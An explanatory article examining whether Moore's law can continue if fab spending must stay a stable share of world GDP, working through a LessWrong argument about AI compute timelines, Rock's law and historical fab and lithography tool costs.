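# Whether Moore's law can continue if a stable share of world GDP must fund semiconductor fabs

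## What do Moore's law, fab costs and world GDP measure?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, first described such a trend in 1965. Under Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. World GDP, the value of all goods and services produced worldwide in a year, takes decades to double after inflation. If chip makers cannot keep claiming a larger share of world GDP, factory costs cannot grow faster than GDP forever. According to one argument in AI forecasting, chip progress must then slow. Checking this argument requires care over units because people use "Moore's law" for several different quantities, companies can record a factory's cost in one year or spread it over many,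 and GDP figures may or may not be adjusted for inflation.

### Chips and the factories that make them

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Advanced chips now carry tens of billions of transistors. Manufacturers build the same circuit at hundreds of places across a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut the wafer into individual chips. Leading factories use wafers 300 millimetres across.

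Lithography is the step that prints the circuit. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals wash away part of the coating, and the remaining pattern controls where the next steps remove or add material. The factory repeats this for many layers, each of which must line up with those below it. Finer patterns generally require light of a shorter wavelength and more expensive machines to produce and steer it.

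Yield is the fraction of the chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, and a speck is more likely to land on a larger chip. Suppose that 80% of chips of a certain size work. A chip with twice the area works only if both halves do, so its yield is roughly 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "3 nm". The number once corresponded to a length on the chip but is now only a label. A new node normally fits more transistors into the same area and needs new equipment.

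A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a four-level building, with production in a clean room on one level and fans, filters, pumps, transformers, pipes and electrical panels on the others. It puts a typical Intel fab at 1,200 production tools, a cost of about $10 billion and a construction time of three to five years. According to Intel's virtual tour of a fab, some tools cost more than $100 million each, and an overhead transport system carries the wafers between tools.

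Other estimates run higher. In a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, put the cost of a new fab at more than $20 billion, with 2,000 tools in a clean room of 40,000 square metres. Only $4–6 billion of that pays for the building and its services. Quartz (2026) similarly puts the building at 20% to 30% of the total cost. The rest is mostly equipment, which matters in explaining why fabs have become expensive. Blaschitz said that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while equipment costs much the same in both places. At these shares, doubling the cost of the building would raise the cost of the whole fab by only about a quarter.

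### Four quantities under one name

The original law was about cost. In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a chip should carry if the aim is to make each component as cheap as possible. (A component could be a transistor or a simpler part such as a resistor.) For simple circuits, adding components is almost free, because the same piece of silicon in the same package holds more of them. Past some point yield drops so fast that the failures eat up the saving. In symbols, if C is the cost of making and packaging one chip, n the number of components on it and Y(n) the yield at that number, then

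cost per working component = C / (n × Y(n)).

With C fixed, the cost falls as long as n rises by a larger percentage than Y falls. It is lowest where adding one per cent more components reduces yield by one per cent.

In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. He expected this number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. It had been doubling roughly every year, and ten more years of doubling would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. Moore calculated that 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch at the spacing that 1965 tools already allowed. The obstacle was yield, which was too low to make such a chip profitable, but he thought engineering effort alone could raise it.

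Thirty years later, Moore remarked in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that "Moore's law" had come to mean "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that forms a straight line on semi-log paper, where steady percentage growth looks straight. Four of these quantities matter here.

The first is the number of transistors per chip, the usual textbook version. The second is density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. The count is density multiplied by chip area, so the two grow at different rates when chips change size. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated these factors for the years since 1959, over which the count on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Chips had grown 20 times larger, and finer lines had raised density 32-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits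 and devices that wasted less of the surface, which brought the total rise in density to some 3,200-fold. By 1975 the best designs had little surface left to save, so Moore expected growth in the count to slow by the end of the decade to a doubling every two years, which is the source of the familiar two-year figure.

Cost per transistor is the cost of making a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. The price a buyer pays also includes the seller's profit and the cost of design. Moore's best-known comparison uses prices. In 1995, a memory chip with over four million transistors sold for less than a single transistor did in 1960. He estimated that the cost of a transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold.

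Computing per dollar is the amount of arithmetic that a dollar of hardware buys. Most AI forecasts use this measure, usually as FLOP per dollar, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Computing per dollar depends on transistor costs, how well designers use the transistors, and how much the seller charges.

A hypothetical example shows that these measures need not change together. Suppose a maker sells a 100-square-millimetre chip with 10 billion transistors at cost. It can reach 20 billion transistors in two ways. It can move to a new node that doubles both transistor density and the cost of a wafer, and use a better design there that triples the arithmetic each chip performs. Or it can stay on the old node and double the chip's area, which doubles the arithmetic.

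| | Starting chip | New node, wafer costs double | Old node, chip twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a finished wafer | $9,600 | $19,200 | $9,600 |
| Chips per wafer, and yield | 600, 80% | 600, 80% | 300, 64% |
| Cost per working chip | $20 | $40 | $50 |
| Transistors per chip | 10 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 100 million | 200 million | 100 million |
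| Cost per billion transistors | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Arithmetic per dollar (start = 100) | 100 | 150 | 80 |

A claim that Moore's law is alive or dead means little unless it specifies the quantity being measured. Transistors per chip double in both columns, so the textbook version of the law holds in both. On the new node, the cost per transistor has stopped falling, but arithmetic per dollar still rises by half, entirely because of better design. On the old node, density doesn't change and both cost measures get worse. If the maker of the new-node chip then doubled its price, arithmetic per dollar would drop from 150 to 75 with no change in the factory.

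### Capital spending and depreciation

Fab costs enter the table through its first row, the cost of a wafer. How much they add depends on how a company spreads them. Capital spending is what a company spends in a year on buildings and equipment. Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads that spending over the years the assets are in use.

A fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year, might require $20 billion in capital spending, most of it before the first wafer is ready to sell. If the owner writes the fab off in equal parts over five years, depreciation is $4 billion a year, or about $6,700 per wafer. If the fab makes only half as many wafers, depreciation per wafer doubles.

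The charge is a little lower in real accounts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, writes off machinery over five years but buildings over 10 to 20. With $15 billion of equipment and $5 billion of building, the example fab would have a yearly charge of $3.25–3.5 billion, or $5,400–5,800 per wafer. From the sixth year, only the building is still being written off and the charge drops below $1,000 per wafer, which is one reason chips from old fabs can be so cheap.

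Depreciation also falls below capital spending when spending grows. A company that raises its capital spending by 15% every year and writes everything off over five years, starting in the year of purchase, will report depreciation of about 77% of its current spending. Depreciation is the right figure for the cost of a wafer, but capital spending is the better measure of the share of world output that goes into fabs, because it counts resources in the year when the industry uses them.

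The industry's total spending on fabs depends on both the price of each fab and how many fabs companies build. If the price doubles and companies build half as many, total spending stays the same.

The price of a fab also means little without its output. Moore's cost estimates in 1995 were for a plant that starts about 5,000 wafers a week. A $20 billion fab of that size, written off over five years, would add more than $15,000 to the cost of each wafer, over twice the figure for the larger fab above. Wafers have also grown. Moore noted that the eight-inch wafers of 1995 had sixteen times the area of the two-inch wafers of 1968, and today's 300-millimetre wafers have more than twice the area of the eight-inch ones.

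### Doubling times and the two kinds of GDP

If something grows by a steady percentage each year, the number of years it takes to double is about 70 divided by that percentage. At 2% a year it doubles in about 35 years, and at 7% in about ten. The exact doubling time at r% a year is ln 2 / ln(1 + r/100) years, and 70 is a rounding of 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. The shortcut is less accurate at higher rates. For a doubling every four years it gives growth of 17.5% a year instead of 18.9%, and for a doubling every two years it gives 35% instead of 41%.

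Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over decades. In twenty years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows about 1,000-fold, while one that doubles every four years grows 32-fold. Moore's law and Rock's law could therefore both hold without making transistors more expensive. If the cost of a fab doubles every four years and the number of transistors it produces doubles every two, the fab cost per transistor halves every four years.

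GDP needs one more distinction. Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, so it rises with inflation even if the world produces nothing extra. Real GDP removes inflation by valuing output at the prices of a fixed reference period, the base year. (Each country picks its own: the notes to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) list 2017 for the United States and 2015 for China.)

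Nominal world GDP is currently growing much faster than real GDP. In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put nominal world output at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and forecast $126.3 trillion for 2026, a rise of almost 7%. The same table in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* forecasts real growth of 2.6% for 2026. Inflation accounts for much of the difference. Exchange rates also contribute, because a weaker dollar raises the dollar value of other countries' output. This makes nominal growth volatile from year to year, so a longer period is a better guide. Nominal output was $87.2 trillion in 2018, and the 2026 forecast implies growth of about 4.7% a year since then.

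At that pace, nominal world GDP doubles in about 15 years. Real GDP, growing at 2.6%, doubles in about 27 years. The IMF's headline growth rate is usually somewhat higher because it adjusts for local prices, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. The IMF's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, GDP would double in about 23 years.

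Companies announce fab prices in current dollars, so the prices should be compared with nominal GDP, which doubles in 15 years. A comparison with real GDP requires adjusting fab prices for inflation too. Otherwise, inflation raises only the fab costs, which exaggerates how much faster they grow than the world economy.

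## How does the argument from world GDP run?

The argument came out of a dispute over when AI will transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one that speeds up world economic growth to 20–30% a year. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, which depends on its price, the efficiency of algorithms and the size of the budget. Cotra assumed the price would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years. After those twenty halvings, a dollar would buy about a million times as much computation.

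In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in February 2022, Barnett (2022) thought this too fast. He pointed out that the price of computing had halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade. Cotra knew of the slowdown but also gave weight to the older, faster trend, because it had lasted much longer and had survived several changes in hardware. Barnett thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

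A reader who said chip making was their industry but not quite their area of expertise gave a different reason for doubt. They suspected that much of the trend came from "throwing a higher and higher percentage of our total economy at the problem". If so, the length of the trend is no reason to expect it to continue, because fab costs were rising the whole time. The commenter wrote that anyone who extends Moore's law for decades has to explain why Rock's law would not hold under the same assumptions. If both continue, the cost of fabs eventually becomes absurd.

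### When one fab would cost as much as the world produces

The commenter used four numbers. The cost of a fab doubles about every 4 years, and the world economy doubles about every 25. TSMC's Fab 18, which started operation in 2020, cost $17 billion. World GDP that year was about $85 trillion.

World GDP was therefore 5,000 times the price of the fab. Since 2 multiplied by itself 12.3 times is about 5,000, the fab has to double 12.3 times more often than GDP to catch up. Each year the fab completes a quarter of a doubling and GDP completes a twenty-fifth, so the gap closes by 0.21 doublings a year:

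years until the two are equal = log₂(5,000) / (1/4 − 1/25) = 12.3 / 0.21 ≈ 58.5.

That puts the crossover at about 2079, which the commenter rounded to 2080. A single fab and a year of world output would each come to some $430 trillion. The commenter called the date an upper bound, since the world cannot put anywhere near all of its output into fabs. The same formula gives the dates for smaller shares:

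| Price of one leading fab, as a share of a year's world GDP | Year on the commenter's growth rates |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2020 |
| 0.1% | 2031 |
| 1% | 2047 |
| 10% | 2063 |
| 100% | 2079 |

The starting values hardly affect the date of the crossover. If the price of Fab 18 were wrong by a factor of two, the crossover would move by less than five years. The calculation compares the full price of a fab with one year of GDP, although construction takes several years. Spreading the cost over four years would delay the crossover by almost ten years, but if companies had four such fabs under construction at once, the date would return to 2079.

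The growth rates matter much more. In a footnote, the commenter cited a McKinsey figure that fab costs grew 13% a year between 2001 and 2014, doubling about every 5.5 years. At that rate, the crossover comes around 2107.

### From fab spending to computing per dollar

The crossover shows that fab costs cannot outgrow GDP forever. The commenter then asked what would happen if fabs took a stable share of the world economy. Their cost could then double only every 25 years instead of every 4, which gives a slowdown factor of 25/4 = 6.25, or "a factor of 6 or so".

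Barnett put the doubling time of FLOP per dollar at 3.5 years. In that time, a fab cost that doubles every 4 years rises by 83%. Suppose this rise paid for the doubling, and the next doubling again needs fabs that cost 83% more. If fab costs can grow only as fast as GDP, the industry needs almost 22 years to afford them. The commenter wrote that the doubling time "becomes more like twenty years".

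The gap between doubling times of 3.5 and 22 years makes a large difference over the period that Cotra was forecasting. In 50 years, a doubling every 3.5 years multiplies FLOP per dollar by about 20,000, while a doubling every 22 years multiplies it by about five. At the slower rate, 40 years' worth of progress at the old rate would take about 240 years, and the commenter doubted that the world economy could keep growing exponentially for that long.

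The commenter, however, offered the twenty-year figure as an example of what would follow if the 3.5-year trend "was fab-driven", and the comment contains no evidence that it was. If only half of the yearly progress depended on rising fab costs, the same slowdown would lengthen the doubling time from 3.5 years to about six. If none of it did, the doubling time would not change.

### The premises

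Written out in full, the argument has seven premises, some of which the commenter stated and some of which the calculation takes for granted.

1. The cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years, and will go on doing so as long as chips improve at the recent pace. (Stated.)
2. World GDP doubles about every 25 years. (Stated.)
3. Both growth rates treat inflation in the same way. (Assumed.)
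4. Companies keep building about as many leading fabs as before, so that total spending grows as fast as the price of one fab. (Assumed.)
5. Spending on fabs cannot grow faster than world GDP for long. (Stated for a share near 100%, assumed for a share near today's.)
6. Rising fab costs paid for the past growth in FLOP per dollar. (Stated, but only as an "if".)
7. Each further doubling of FLOP per dollar will need the same percentage rise in fab costs as the last one. (Assumed in the original comment. The commenter defended a version of it in later replies about smaller fabs.)

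The crossover date follows from premises 1 to 3. The slowdown in fab spending also depends on premises 4 and 5, and the twenty-year doubling time depends on all seven.

Premise 3 is false as the commenter applied it, because the fab prices include inflation and the 25-year doubling time for GDP does not. Using nominal GDP's doubling time of 15 years, the slowdown factor would be a little under four.

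Premise 5 seems to me to go furthest beyond what the arithmetic supports. One fab plainly cannot absorb the whole world's output, but it does not follow that the share has to stop rising now, when a single fab costs a few hundredths of one per cent of GDP. At the commenter's growth rates, Rock's law could continue until 2047 before one fab cost 1% of a year's output. The crossover calculation shows that the trend must slow at some point this century, but not whether that will happen in five years or in forty.

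Premise 2 also interacts oddly with the forecast under dispute. Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes the economy grow by 20–30% a year. An economy growing that fast doubles every three or four years and so keeps up with Rock's law, which would remove or at least loosen the limit on fab spending. The argument isn't circular, because it concerns how much hardware progress the world can afford before transformative AI exists. But the 2080 date does depend on how AI affects growth.

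### Moore's version of 1995

Moore had reached a similar conclusion 27 years earlier, with an argument that explains more about where the limit comes from. He started with the cost of equipment. When Intel set up its first factory in 1968, a typical machine cost about $12,000. In 1995, he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years, a thousand times as much. The new machines handled much larger wafers but did not process noticeably more of them per hour. Fabs then under construction would cost more than $2 billion each, and he expected work on the first $3 billion plant to begin by 1998.

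He told his audience of lithography engineers that capital costs were rising far faster than the industry's revenue. Until then, chip makers had made up the difference by improving yields and using their equipment more fully, but he saw little room left for either. The remaining way to pay for costlier fabs was to sell more chips, and at this point he brought in world GDP.

By Moore's figures, the semiconductor industry equalled about 0.1% of gross world product in 1986. If it stayed on the same growth trend, it would reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025, and "we will be everything by the middle of the century". He did not believe this, of course. He said that much over 1% would surprise him, and that the great industries of the past, such as cars, had never come close to 1%. (The industry did fall behind his trend line in the following decade.)

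Moore compared the whole industry's sales with world output, while the LessWrong commenter compared the price of one fab with world output. The two shares grow at similar rates. The industry's share doubles about every six years in Moore's extrapolation, and the fab's share doubles about every five years in the commenter's.

A simple identity connects the two versions:

fab spending / world GDP = (fab spending / chip sales) × (chip sales / world GDP).

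Suppose chip makers spend 20% of their sales on fabs and chip sales are 0.5% of world GDP. Fabs then take 0.1% of world GDP. That share can grow if chip makers put more of their revenue into fabs, or if the world spends more of its income on chips. Both kinds of growth are limited, because chip makers also have to pay for staff, materials and research, and their customers need food and housing as well as electronics. If chip makers could never spend more than 30% of sales on fabs, and Moore was right that chips would not go much above 1% of world output, then fabs could never take much more than 0.3%. This limit is far tighter than the 100% in the crossover calculation, and premise 5 requires this kind of reasoning. However, both ceilings are based only on judgement, and Moore himself said that he did not know how large the industry's share could become.

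He was less hesitant about the consequence, saying that "the rate of technological progress is going to be controlled from financial realities." He thought the financial problem was at least as big as the technical one of printing lines a tenth of a micron wide.

### Forecasts that gave a date

Others have tried to predict when fabs would become too expensive to fund. *Why Quantum Information Processing* (2003) cited rising fab costs as a reason to research quantum computers. Assuming that the cost of a fab doubles with every chip generation, it projected a cost of about $40 billion by 2010, or roughly 10% of that year's chip market. The actual cost was far lower. The online essay *Slowing Moore's Law* puts it at about $2 billion in 2004 and $5 billion in 2010.

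In 2009 the market research firm iSuppli forecast that Moore's law would, as Feldman (2009) put it, "run out of money before it runs out of technology". Len Jelinek, iSuppli's director for semiconductor manufacturing, told Evertiq in *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009) that at the 18 nm node, tools would start to become "too expensive to depreciate with volume production", meaning that a fab could not sell enough chips to earn back the price of its machines. Manufacturers have since reached nodes that they call 3 nm.

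These misses don't refute the general argument, since a trend can end later than people expect. But they bear on premises 1 and 7, because in some periods chip makers held down the price of a fab while still improving their chips. Ross described one such period in a 2003 article that *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes at length. According to Ross, Rock originally observed that the cost of semiconductor *tools* doubles every four years. People had inferred that a fab would cost $5 billion by the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003. VLSI Research put the real price in 2003 at $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. Over roughly the same years, throughput had risen from about 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s to 40 or 50. So there was more room for manufacturing efficiency than Moore had thought in 1995. However, a single firm's estimate over about five years is weak evidence, and fab prices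 soon began rising again.

Ross also argued that a $100 billion fab would be a good investment if it could make transistors so cheaply that it undercut a $10 billion competitor, provided that some coalition of companies or even continents could raise the money. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a high price alone makes a fab uneconomic, but a weaker reply to Moore, because the fab's owners would still have to sell well over $100 billion worth of chips to get their money back. The size of the market therefore limits them too.

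### A slowdown or a stop?

Rupp and Selberherr (2010), in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*, expected progress to slow rather than halt on a particular day. They compared this to 1975, when Moore saw the gains from clever layout run out. They thought the industry might soon use up "economically unlimited growth" in the same way. Transistor counts would then rise more slowly and take longer to reach the physical limit.

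An economic limit of this kind therefore delays the physical one. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip can double ten more times. At one doubling every two years, the industry reaches the physical limit in 20 years. If limited funding slows the pace to one doubling every four years, it takes 40. The LessWrong argument also implies that chips will keep improving at whatever rate world economic growth can fund.

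*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviews earlier proposed limits. According to two calculations from basic physical constants, Moore's law could continue for another 150 or 600 years, but Markov considered these bounds too loose to matter for practical computers. The industry's own roadmap estimated 10 to 20 years, for a mixture of technological and economic reasons. The commenter's economic limit, the crossover at just under 60 years, falls between the roadmap's estimate and the physical bounds. Like the physical bounds, it is an upper limit, and the trend could easily end much sooner.

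Markov was especially skeptical of cost limits. He wrote that near-term constraints always come down to costs and capital, but are then "explained away" by new markets for electronics, a growing population and a growing world economy. He took the point from a 2013 article by Chien and Karamcheti and did not develop it.

Of Markov's three replies, only new markets answer the argument from world GDP. The other two, a larger population and a richer world, raise GDP, and premise 2 already includes that growth. New markets can raise the share of world output spent on chips, as phones did and AI data centres are doing now. At the commenter's growth rates, each tenfold rise in the share of GDP that goes to fabs would keep Rock's law going for another 16 years.

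## How fast have fab costs risen?

The price of a leading fab, not adjusted for inflation, rose from about $4 million around 1970 to about $30 billion in 2026. That is almost 13 doublings, or one every 4.4 years on average, close to the four-year doubling in Rock's law. Prices doubled about every three years until 1995, barely moved for several years around 2000, and have doubled about every six years since then. Fabs have also become much larger, so the cost per wafer of capacity has risen far more slowly than the cost per fab.

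### From $4 million to $30 billion

Nenni, in *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, puts the price of a fab in the late 1960s and early 1970s at around $4 million, or about $31 million in 2024 dollars. Later in the 1970s the price approached $10 million, and some in the industry complained that equipment was becoming ruinously expensive. The chip analyst Hutcheson points out in *Design Costs too high?* that many types of fab machine now cost more than that. He argues that the complaint must have been false because chip makers still queue to buy the machines. The queues show that fabs are still worth building at today's prices, but not that prices can keep outgrowing the economy, because the chip industry of the 1970s was small and had decades of growth ahead of it.

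Moore described $2 billion plants in 1995 and expected a $3 billion plant by 1998, which implies cost growth of about 14% a year. His series is unusual because he fixed the size of the plant at 5,000 wafers a week, so a rise in price reflects costlier production rather than a bigger factory. He attributed the rise to the price of tools and the growing number of layers on a chip.

The price of a fab stayed at about $2 billion until 2003, by VLSI Research's estimates. *Slowing Moore's Law* also shows slow growth, from $1.5 billion in 1998 to $2 billion in 2004, or about 5% a year. But the same essay quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who wrote in 2004 that a fab cost $3 billion and that the price was doubling every three years.

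Fab costs then started rising again. Intel's Fab 32 cost an estimated $3 billion in 2007, and TSMC's Fab 15 an estimated $9.3 billion in 2012. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) cites an industry estimate of $7 billion for a new plant in 2017. But that year the head of the chip maker GlobalFoundries expected a 7 nm fab to cost $10–12 billion, and TSMC's next fab was estimated at $20 billion. More recently, Nenni lists two Intel fabs in Arizona at $15 billion each and a Samsung fab in Texas at $25 billion. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of building and equipping a 2 nm fab at $25–35 billion.

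All the prices in this table are nominal. Only Moore's comes with a number of wafers.

| Year | Fab | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | Typical fab | $4 million | Nenni |
| 1970s | Leading fab | Almost $10 million | Hutcheson |
| 1995 | Under construction, 5,000 eight-inch wafers a week | Over $2 billion | Moore |
| 2003 | Typical new fab | $2 billion | VLSI Research |
| 2007 | Intel Fab 32 | $3 billion | *Slowing Moore's Law* |
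| 2010 | Leading fab | $5 billion | *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2012 | TSMC Fab 15 | $9.3 billion | *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2017 | New fab | $7 billion | Thompson and Spanuth |
| 2020 | TSMC Fab 18 | $17 billion | *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* |
| 2026 | 2 nm fab | $25–35 billion | TechSpot |

The apparent fall in costs between 2012 and 2017 is a reason to doubt the quality of these numbers. Some are for a typical fab and others for a single very large site, and many are budgets that companies announced before they had finished building. Estimates for 2017 range from $7 billion to $20 billion, so growth rates over a few years mean very little.

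Estimates of the doubling time are less sensitive to errors in the 2026 price when they cover a longer period. If that price were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time since 1970 would change by only about four months. The doubling time since 2003 is 5.9 years if a 2 nm fab costs $30 billion, but it would be 4.7 years at $60 billion and 7.9 years at $15 billion.

### Rock's law and its rivals

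Split at 1995 and 2003, the record looks like this:

| Period | Change in price | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1995 | $4 million to $2 billion | 28% | 2.8 years |
| 1995–2003 | None | 0% | – |
| 2003–2026 | $2 billion to $30 billion | 12% | 5.9 years |
| 1970–2026 | $4 million to $30 billion | 17% | 4.4 years |

Rock's law is a good summary of the whole period only because very fast growth before 1995 makes up for slower growth since.

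Two published growth rates for the later years agree with this. The first is McKinsey's figure of 13% a year from 2001 to 2014, which the LessWrong commenter offered as an alternative to Rock's law. It comes from *Memory*, an article on the memory-chip business by Bauer, Burghardt and colleagues (2015), and covers the combined cost of a leading fab and of developing the manufacturing process that runs in it. That total rose from just under $2 billion to about $10 billion.

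The article's text gives a slightly different account, in which the cost of a new fab alone rose from $1.7 billion to as much as $10 billion, which would be 14.6% a year. The two accounts conflict, since developing a process also costs money, but they give similar doubling times, 5.7 years for the first and 5.1 years for the second.

The other rate is lower and covers a longer period. Thompson and Spanuth found that the cost of a leading fab had risen 11% a year over 25 years, according to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019). At that rate, the cost doubles every 6.6 years.

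*Why Quantum Information Processing* predicted a $40 billion fab by 2010, far above the actual price of about $5 billion. Starting from $2 billion in 2003, the price would have had to double about every 19 months to reach $40 billion. Rock's law gives $6.7 billion from the same starting point, which is much closer to the actual price. The failed forecast therefore counts against a faster version of Rock's law, and only slightly against the usual one.

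### Why fabs became more expensive

Equipment makes up most of the price of a fab, and lithography machines are the most expensive equipment. Their prices have closely followed the original form of Rock's law, which is about tools (Ross 2003, *5 Commandments*). Moore put the price of a tool at $12,000 in 1968 and expected it to reach $12 million by about 1997. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives prices of $40 million for 2009 and up to $50 million for 2012.

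The next jump came with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light used in older machines. EUV light can print much finer lines, but it is hard to produce. The machine fires a laser pulse at a droplet of molten tin about 25 microns wide to flatten it, then a second, stronger pulse turns the tin into a plasma that gives off the light.

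The commenter who made the argument from world GDP, in the discussion under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, compared prices using the 2021 annual report of ASML, the Dutch company that makes most lithography equipment. ASML sold 42 EUV machines that year for about €150 million each, and 81 advanced DUV machines for about €61 million each. Its newest EUV machines print finer lines by gathering light over a wider angle. They are called high-NA machines, after the numerical aperture that measures this angle, and cost about €350 million ($380 million) each in 2024.

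The price rose from $12,000 to $380 million in 56 years, doubling every 3.7 years on average. As with fabs, it rose faster early on, doubling every 2.9 years until 1997 and every 5.4 years after that.

A more expensive tool doesn't have to make chips more expensive if it processes enough additional silicon. But by Moore's time, the price of a tool relative to the silicon it could process had risen about 60-fold since 1968, even allowing for larger wafers.

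Before EUV was ready, chip makers printed very fine patterns with DUV light by splitting the pattern for one layer across two or more masks. This technique, called multipatterning, requires more coating, etching and cleaning for every extra exposure. McKinsey's *Moore's law* attributes much of the rise in costs from the 32 and 28 nm nodes onward to multipatterning and the price of lithography tools. It estimates that going from 32 nm to 22 nm raised fabrication costs by about 40% and process development costs by about 45%.

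An EUV machine can print in one exposure what otherwise takes several. By the commenter's figures, it costs 2.5 times as much as a DUV machine but completes only about 40% as many wafer passes a year, so each pass requires about six times as much capital. EUV saves money only on layers where one exposure replaces several others and their associated steps.

The second cause of rising costs is the growing number of manufacturing steps. Nenni writes that early integrated circuits needed five to ten masks and dozens of steps, while a leading chip today may need 80 or more masks and thousands of steps. With more steps, a fab needs more machines for the same output. A machine that can handle a million wafer passes a year can process 100,000 wafers that each need ten passes, but only 12,500 wafers that each need 80.

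The extra machines also take up room. Dieseldorff, an analyst at the trade association SEMI, reported that since 2012 fabs had lost capacity whenever their owners upgraded them to nodes of about 30 nm or below. The newer processes had more steps, so the fabs produced fewer wafers per square foot of clean room. To keep its output constant, a company therefore needs a bigger building as well as more machines.

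The third cause is that companies chose to build larger fabs, partly to spread overheads and keep their tools busy. McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing*, written around 2020, describes fabs growing from 20,000 wafer starts a week to 100,000 within a few years. These look more like monthly figures, since SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020) gives an average of 75,000 wafers a month, or about 17,000 a week, for fabs that make 3D NAND, a type of memory chip. Even a fab of that size processes almost eight times as much silicon as the plant in Moore's estimates, after allowing for larger wafers.

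### Cost per fab and cost per wafer

A larger fab costs more to build, but its size doesn't make its chips more expensive. Dividing the cost by the number of wafers the fab can make in a year adjusts for size. Moore's plant made 260,000 eight-inch wafers a year and cost $2 billion, or about $7,700 per wafer of yearly capacity. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area, so equivalent capacity would have cost about $17,300 per wafer.

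For 2026, suppose that a 2 nm fab costs $30 billion and makes 50,000 wafers a month. The comparison is then:

| | 1995 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the fab | $2 billion | $30 billion | 15-fold |
| Wafers per year | 260,000 | 600,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Diameter of a wafer | 200 mm | 300 mm | 2.25-fold in area |
| Price per 300 mm wafer (or equal area) of yearly capacity | $17,300 | $50,000 | 2.9-fold |

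Multiplying the increases in the lower three rows gives the 15-fold rise in the first row. More than half of the growth in the price of a fab, measured in doublings, came from processing more silicon. The price of a fab grew by 9% a year over this period, but the price per unit of capacity grew by only 3.5% a year, not much faster than inflation.

The estimated growth in the price of capacity depends on the assumed size of the 2 nm fab. It is 5.2% a year if the fab makes 30,000 wafers a month and 1.2% if it makes 100,000. In every case, the price has risen much more slowly than Rock's law suggests.

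But fab costs have probably risen faster in recent years than their average rate since 1995. McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing* puts a fab module for 10 nm chips at $1.7 billion and one for 5 nm chips at $5.4 billion. (A module must be only part of a large site, since TSMC's Fab 18, which makes 5 nm chips, cost $17 billion.) If the two modules have the same capacity, which McKinsey doesn't specify, the cost per unit of capacity more than tripled over two node transitions.

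There are reasons to think that cost growth really did speed up. After 1995, the industry moved from 200 to 300-millimetre wafers, which more than doubled the silicon on each wafer, and tools became faster at around the same time. When McKinsey wrote *Moore's law*, the industry expected in its roadmaps to have equipment for even larger, 450-millimetre wafers by 2018, but chip makers never adopted them. Without another such change, the price of capacity will probably grow faster than its 30-year average.

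### The slowdown factor without the mix of units

The LessWrong commenter's slowdown factor of about six compares nominal fab costs with real GDP. The 25-year doubling time for GDP came from an OECD projection of about 3% real growth a year until 2060. The table below corrects the mismatch in two ways, first using nominal figures for both fab costs and GDP, then using real figures for both. It assumes that nominal GDP doubles every 15 years and real GDP every 25, which implies inflation of about 1.9% a year. The last column removes that inflation from fab costs.

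| Nominal growth in fab costs | Original comparison (nominal fabs, real GDP) | Both nominal | Both real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's law, doubling every 4 years | 6.3 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 13% a year, doubling every 5.7 years | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 11% a year, doubling every 6.6 years | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The last two columns differ because inflation adds the same amount to both growth rates, which brings their ratio closer to one. The real comparison is better for estimating how much chip progress must slow. Inflation raises the price of a fab without improving what it can make, so only growth beyond inflation can pay for a better one.

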